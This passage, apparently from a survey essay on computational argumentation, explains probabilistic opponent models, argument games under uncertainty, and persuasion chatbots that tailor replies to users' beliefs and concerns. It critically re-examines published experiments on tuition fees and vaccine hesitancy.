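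She could instead raise the objection herself and answer it, for example by pointing out that there is a full moon. This risks teaching him an objection he didn't have. If her answer satisfies him with probability q, g2 fails with probability 0.86 × (1 − q), compared with 0.86 × 0.6 if she doesn't mention the lamps. Raising the objection therefore helps only if q is above 0.4, the probability that he didn't already know of it.

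### One argument at a time

These scores include the effect of every relevant argument in a graph, but in a real dispute people have to choose which arguments to use. Grossi and van der Hoek study this choice with a game in which a proponent states an argument and the players then take turns attacking each other's last argument. A player who has no reply loses, and a dispute that never ends counts as a loss for the proponent. When both players know the graph, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the opening argument is in the grounded extension. Grossi and van der Hoek call this match *adequacy*.

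They then make the graph uncertain. In their courtroom example, argument a is that a witness saw the defendant leaving the crime scene. Argument b is that she is short-sighted, c is that she was wearing glasses, and d is that the scene was dark and she was too far away. The lawyers don't know which attacks the judge will recognise:

| Probability | Attacks the judge recognises | Is a in the grounded extension? |
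|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | d on a, c on b | no |
| 0.5 | b on a, c on b | yes |
| 0.4 | b on a | no |

The acceptance probability of a is 0.5. This is also the best result the prosecutor can guarantee if the lawyers find out which kind of judge they have before they speak. Grossi and van der Hoek prove that these two values are equal for any distribution over graphs.

If they don't find out, adequacy fails. The defence lawyer can answer a with b or d, but not both. Playing d wins only before the judge in the first row, who has probability 0.1. Playing b wins before the judge in the last row, who has probability 0.4, even after the prosecutor replies with c. So the defence should play b, and the prosecutor wins with probability 0.6, although a is acceptable with probability only 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is the probability of the judge in the first row, before whom d would have won.

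Grossi and van der Hoek conjecture that letting players state several arguments at once would restore adequacy. It does here, because b and d together defeat a before both persuadable judges, which brings the prosecutor back to 0.5. Their later paper, *Audience-Based Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, defines a class of games in which the audience's type is uncertain and proves that these games remain adequate under this uncertainty.

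### Predicting the reply

To plan more than one move ahead, the modeller also has to predict what her friend will say, which depends on what arguments he thinks she has. Suppose she proposes walking, and he knows about both the forecast and the lamps but has time for only one objection. She can answer the forecast objection, because the forecast is for tomorrow, but she has no answer about the lamps. If he knows about her answer, he will mention the lamps and win. If he doesn't, he is equally likely to raise either objection. With a 0.2 probability that he knows, she wins with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A model of his arguments alone would leave out the probability that he knows her answer.

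Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, use nested models, which contain a speaker's beliefs about what her opponent knows, including what he believes about her. The simplest version uses one such model to find her best move. A second assigns probabilities to several possible models. A third adds *virtual arguments*, which the speaker doesn't know but presumes to exist and to interact with the arguments she does know. This gives her a crude way to allow for risk. In their tests, these additions improved an agent's performance in a dialogue. The method assumes that the opponent argues optimally, but people often don't.

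Hadoux and colleagues describe a planning method that needs weaker assumptions about the opponent's behaviour. It looks for a strategy that has a certain probability of succeeding whatever the opponent says. Such a strategy is cautious, because it also has to allow for replies that the opponent would never make.

What an opponent says can reveal arguments that he hasn't mentioned. A friend who complains about dark streets may also dislike walking through the park. In *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, Hadjinikolis et al. (2013) use the speaker's past experience to add information to an opponent model that is likely to go with what the model already contains. Calculating these likelihoods exactly takes exponential time, so they estimate them by random sampling. Extending the model this way would be pointless under the independence assumption, because learning that the opponent has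 one argument would not change the probability that he has another.

### Choosing by belief

Two people who know the same arguments may need different replies because they believe different ones. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) gives the example of a student who won't join a programme to stop smoking and doesn't say why. She may believe that giving up would make her lose too much weight, or gain too much. An adviser has to guess which she believes before choosing an answer.

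One chatbot uses the epistemic approach and updates its estimates of the user's beliefs as it simulates a dialogue. Suppose the user believes the chatbot's goal to degree 0.8, an objection to it to degree 0.6, and a reply to the objection to degree 0.7. The attacks first lower belief in the goal to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32 and belief in the objection to 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18. Because the user no longer believes the objection, belief in the goal then rises by a fraction (1 − 0.18) of the 0.68 that separates it from 1, and ends at 0.32 + (1 − 0.18) × 0.68 ≈ 0.88.

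That is higher than the initial 0.8, so hearing an objection and its reply would leave the user more convinced than hearing neither. Hadoux and colleagues intended the user to end up less convinced, since Rahwan's experiments found that belief recovers only partly after an objection is answered. Their worked example with these values gives 0.71, but only because it also raises belief in the objection to about 0.43, which their written rule doesn't allow while the user believes the reply.

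The chatbot also takes into account *concerns*, the things a person cares about, such as student debt or the quality of education. For example, a fundraiser for a hospital could mention its cancer research or its equipment for deaf people. A professor may believe both claims equally but probably cares more about research. Hadoux and colleagues score a dialogue from 0 to 1 by how well the chatbot's arguments match the concerns that people like the user rank highly. They multiply this score by the final belief in the goal, so a concern score of 0.75 and a belief of 0.8 give a reward of 0.6. At each turn, the chatbot simulates 1,000 possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best rewards.

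### Did the model help?

Hadoux and colleagues tested this method with a chatbot that argued about British university tuition fees, then £9,000 a year. Participants rated their view of abolishing the fees from −3 to 3, and the chatbot argued for the other side. Participants chose their objections from menus, which also let them disagree without giving a reason. A baseline chatbot used the same graphs and rules but picked its replies at random.

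In the table, a dialogue is *complete* if the chatbot answered every objection and the user never chose to disagree without a listed reason.

| | With the user model | Random replies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 126 | 119 |
| Average change towards the goal | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the goal | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Share of dialogues that were complete | 82.5% | 64.7% |
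| Average change, complete dialogues | 0.165 | 0.203 |
| Average change, other dialogues | 0.152 | 0.022 |

Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the user model helped, because the change in belief was statistically significant when the chatbot used the model but not when it didn't. But a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. They report no direct test of the difference, which was only 0.023 on a six-point range. The share of people who moved towards the goal differed by about 3 percentage points, and with groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10. More people also moved away from the goal when the chatbot used the model.

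Even if the small advantage is real, it may have little to do with beliefs or concerns. The random chatbot left some of the user's objections unanswered in 19% of its dialogues, compared with 2% for the chatbot with the model, and it did worst in these incomplete dialogues. In complete dialogues, it did slightly better than the chatbot with the model. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants weren't randomly assigned to complete or incomplete dialogues. Still, a baseline that answered every objection would have tested tailoring more fairly.

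Studies that modelled only concerns report clearer benefits. Hadoux and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with 100 people, in which choosing replies by the user's ranking of concerns made dialogues more persuasive than choosing at random. They also report that concerns were effective in a 2020 chatbot by Chalaguine and Hunter, which used over 1,000 crowdsourced arguments about tuition fees and let people type freely. According to the survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), this chatbot matched each message to the most similar argument in its graph. If nothing was similar enough, it gave a default reply based on the user's concerns. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019) found no considerable difference in appeal between several types of argument and criticised other work for ignoring what the user cares about.

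More recent chatbots can address a concern without an argument graph. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which a language model talked to parents about the HPV vaccine. The researchers first surveyed the parents about their reasons for hesitating, then instructed the model to mention each parent's top concern in its first message and ask about others afterwards. The trial's two versions of the chatbot both had this instruction, so comparing them can't show how much it helps to know the concern. Including a chatbot that opened with a randomly chosen concern would have tested this.

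None of these experiments used a distribution over the user's possible graphs to choose what to say. The evidence from people is therefore about their degrees of belief and their concerns, while the results for uncertain graphs come from proofs and tests with software agents.

### Winning the argument without persuading anyone

In a complete dialogue the chatbot had the last word on every point, so grounded, preferred and stable semantics all accept its goal, but that was not enough to persuade everyone. Of the 104 people who had complete dialogues with the tailored chatbot, 56% moved towards the goal, nearly all by less than one point, and 37.5% moved away from it. Opinions had barely changed in the flu-vaccine study either.

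This doesn't refute the constellation approach, because the goal was acceptable in the researchers' graph but not necessarily in the user's. The fees experiment collected no data on which attacks users recognised.

The approach has a harder problem with someone who accepts an argument but doesn't act on it. Suppose half of the people who accept g1 would agree to walk, compared with 80% of those who accept g2, because a warm evening is a weaker attraction than the river. If nobody who rejects the argument agrees to walk, g1 succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and g2 with probability 0.49 × 0.8 ≈ 0.39. The river argument, g2, is again the better choice, even after the remark about the dark street. The modeller can ignore the step from accepting an argument to agreeing to walk only if that step is about equally likely for every argument she is considering.

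Studies also measure success differently. In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), participants rated chatbots on qualities such as how clear, enjoyable and persuasive they were, but people can find an argument persuasive without changing their minds. Hadoux and colleagues measured belief directly, but they point out that believing a goal, intending to act on it and acting on it are all different.

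### When the opponent hides his arguments

Suppose she mentions the river and he doesn't object. After his remark about the street, the probability that he had an objection was 0.51. If he voices nine objections out of ten, his silence lowers it to about 0.10. If he voices only three out of ten, his silence lowers it only to about 0.43. Silence is therefore good evidence that someone has no objection only if they usually speak up, so she needs to estimate how frank he is as well as what he knows.

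When the fees chatbot simulated a user, it allowed for the user withholding some objections. It ranked the objections that the simulated user believed, picked a random number, and used that many from the top of the ranking. If every number from zero to three is equally likely, a user with three objections withholds all of them a quarter of the time. But people don't withhold arguments at random. The patient with an embarrassing secret may be hiding the reason that matters most to him, which this simulation would rank first and so be most likely to reveal.

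In about 15% of the dialogues with the tailored chatbot and 18% of those with the random one, the user disagreed at least once without choosing any of the listed reasons. Hadoux and colleagues take this to mean that their graphs should have contained more arguments. But some of these users may have been unable or unwilling to give a reason, as in the flu-vaccine study. A modeller can use the virtual arguments of Rienstra and colleagues to represent an unseen objection, but not to work out how to answer it.

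An opponent can also mislead her on purpose. Perhaps her friend has seen the forecast and wants her to bring up the weather so that he can win the argument. He would then complain about his street whether or not he minds the dark. Because the remark is equally likely in both cases, she should keep the probability that he minds at 0.4, and g2 should still score higher. To notice this, she needs a nested model that includes his plans for influencing her. A chatbot may have an advantage, since Hadoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients can be more truthful with an artificial agent than with a human specialist.
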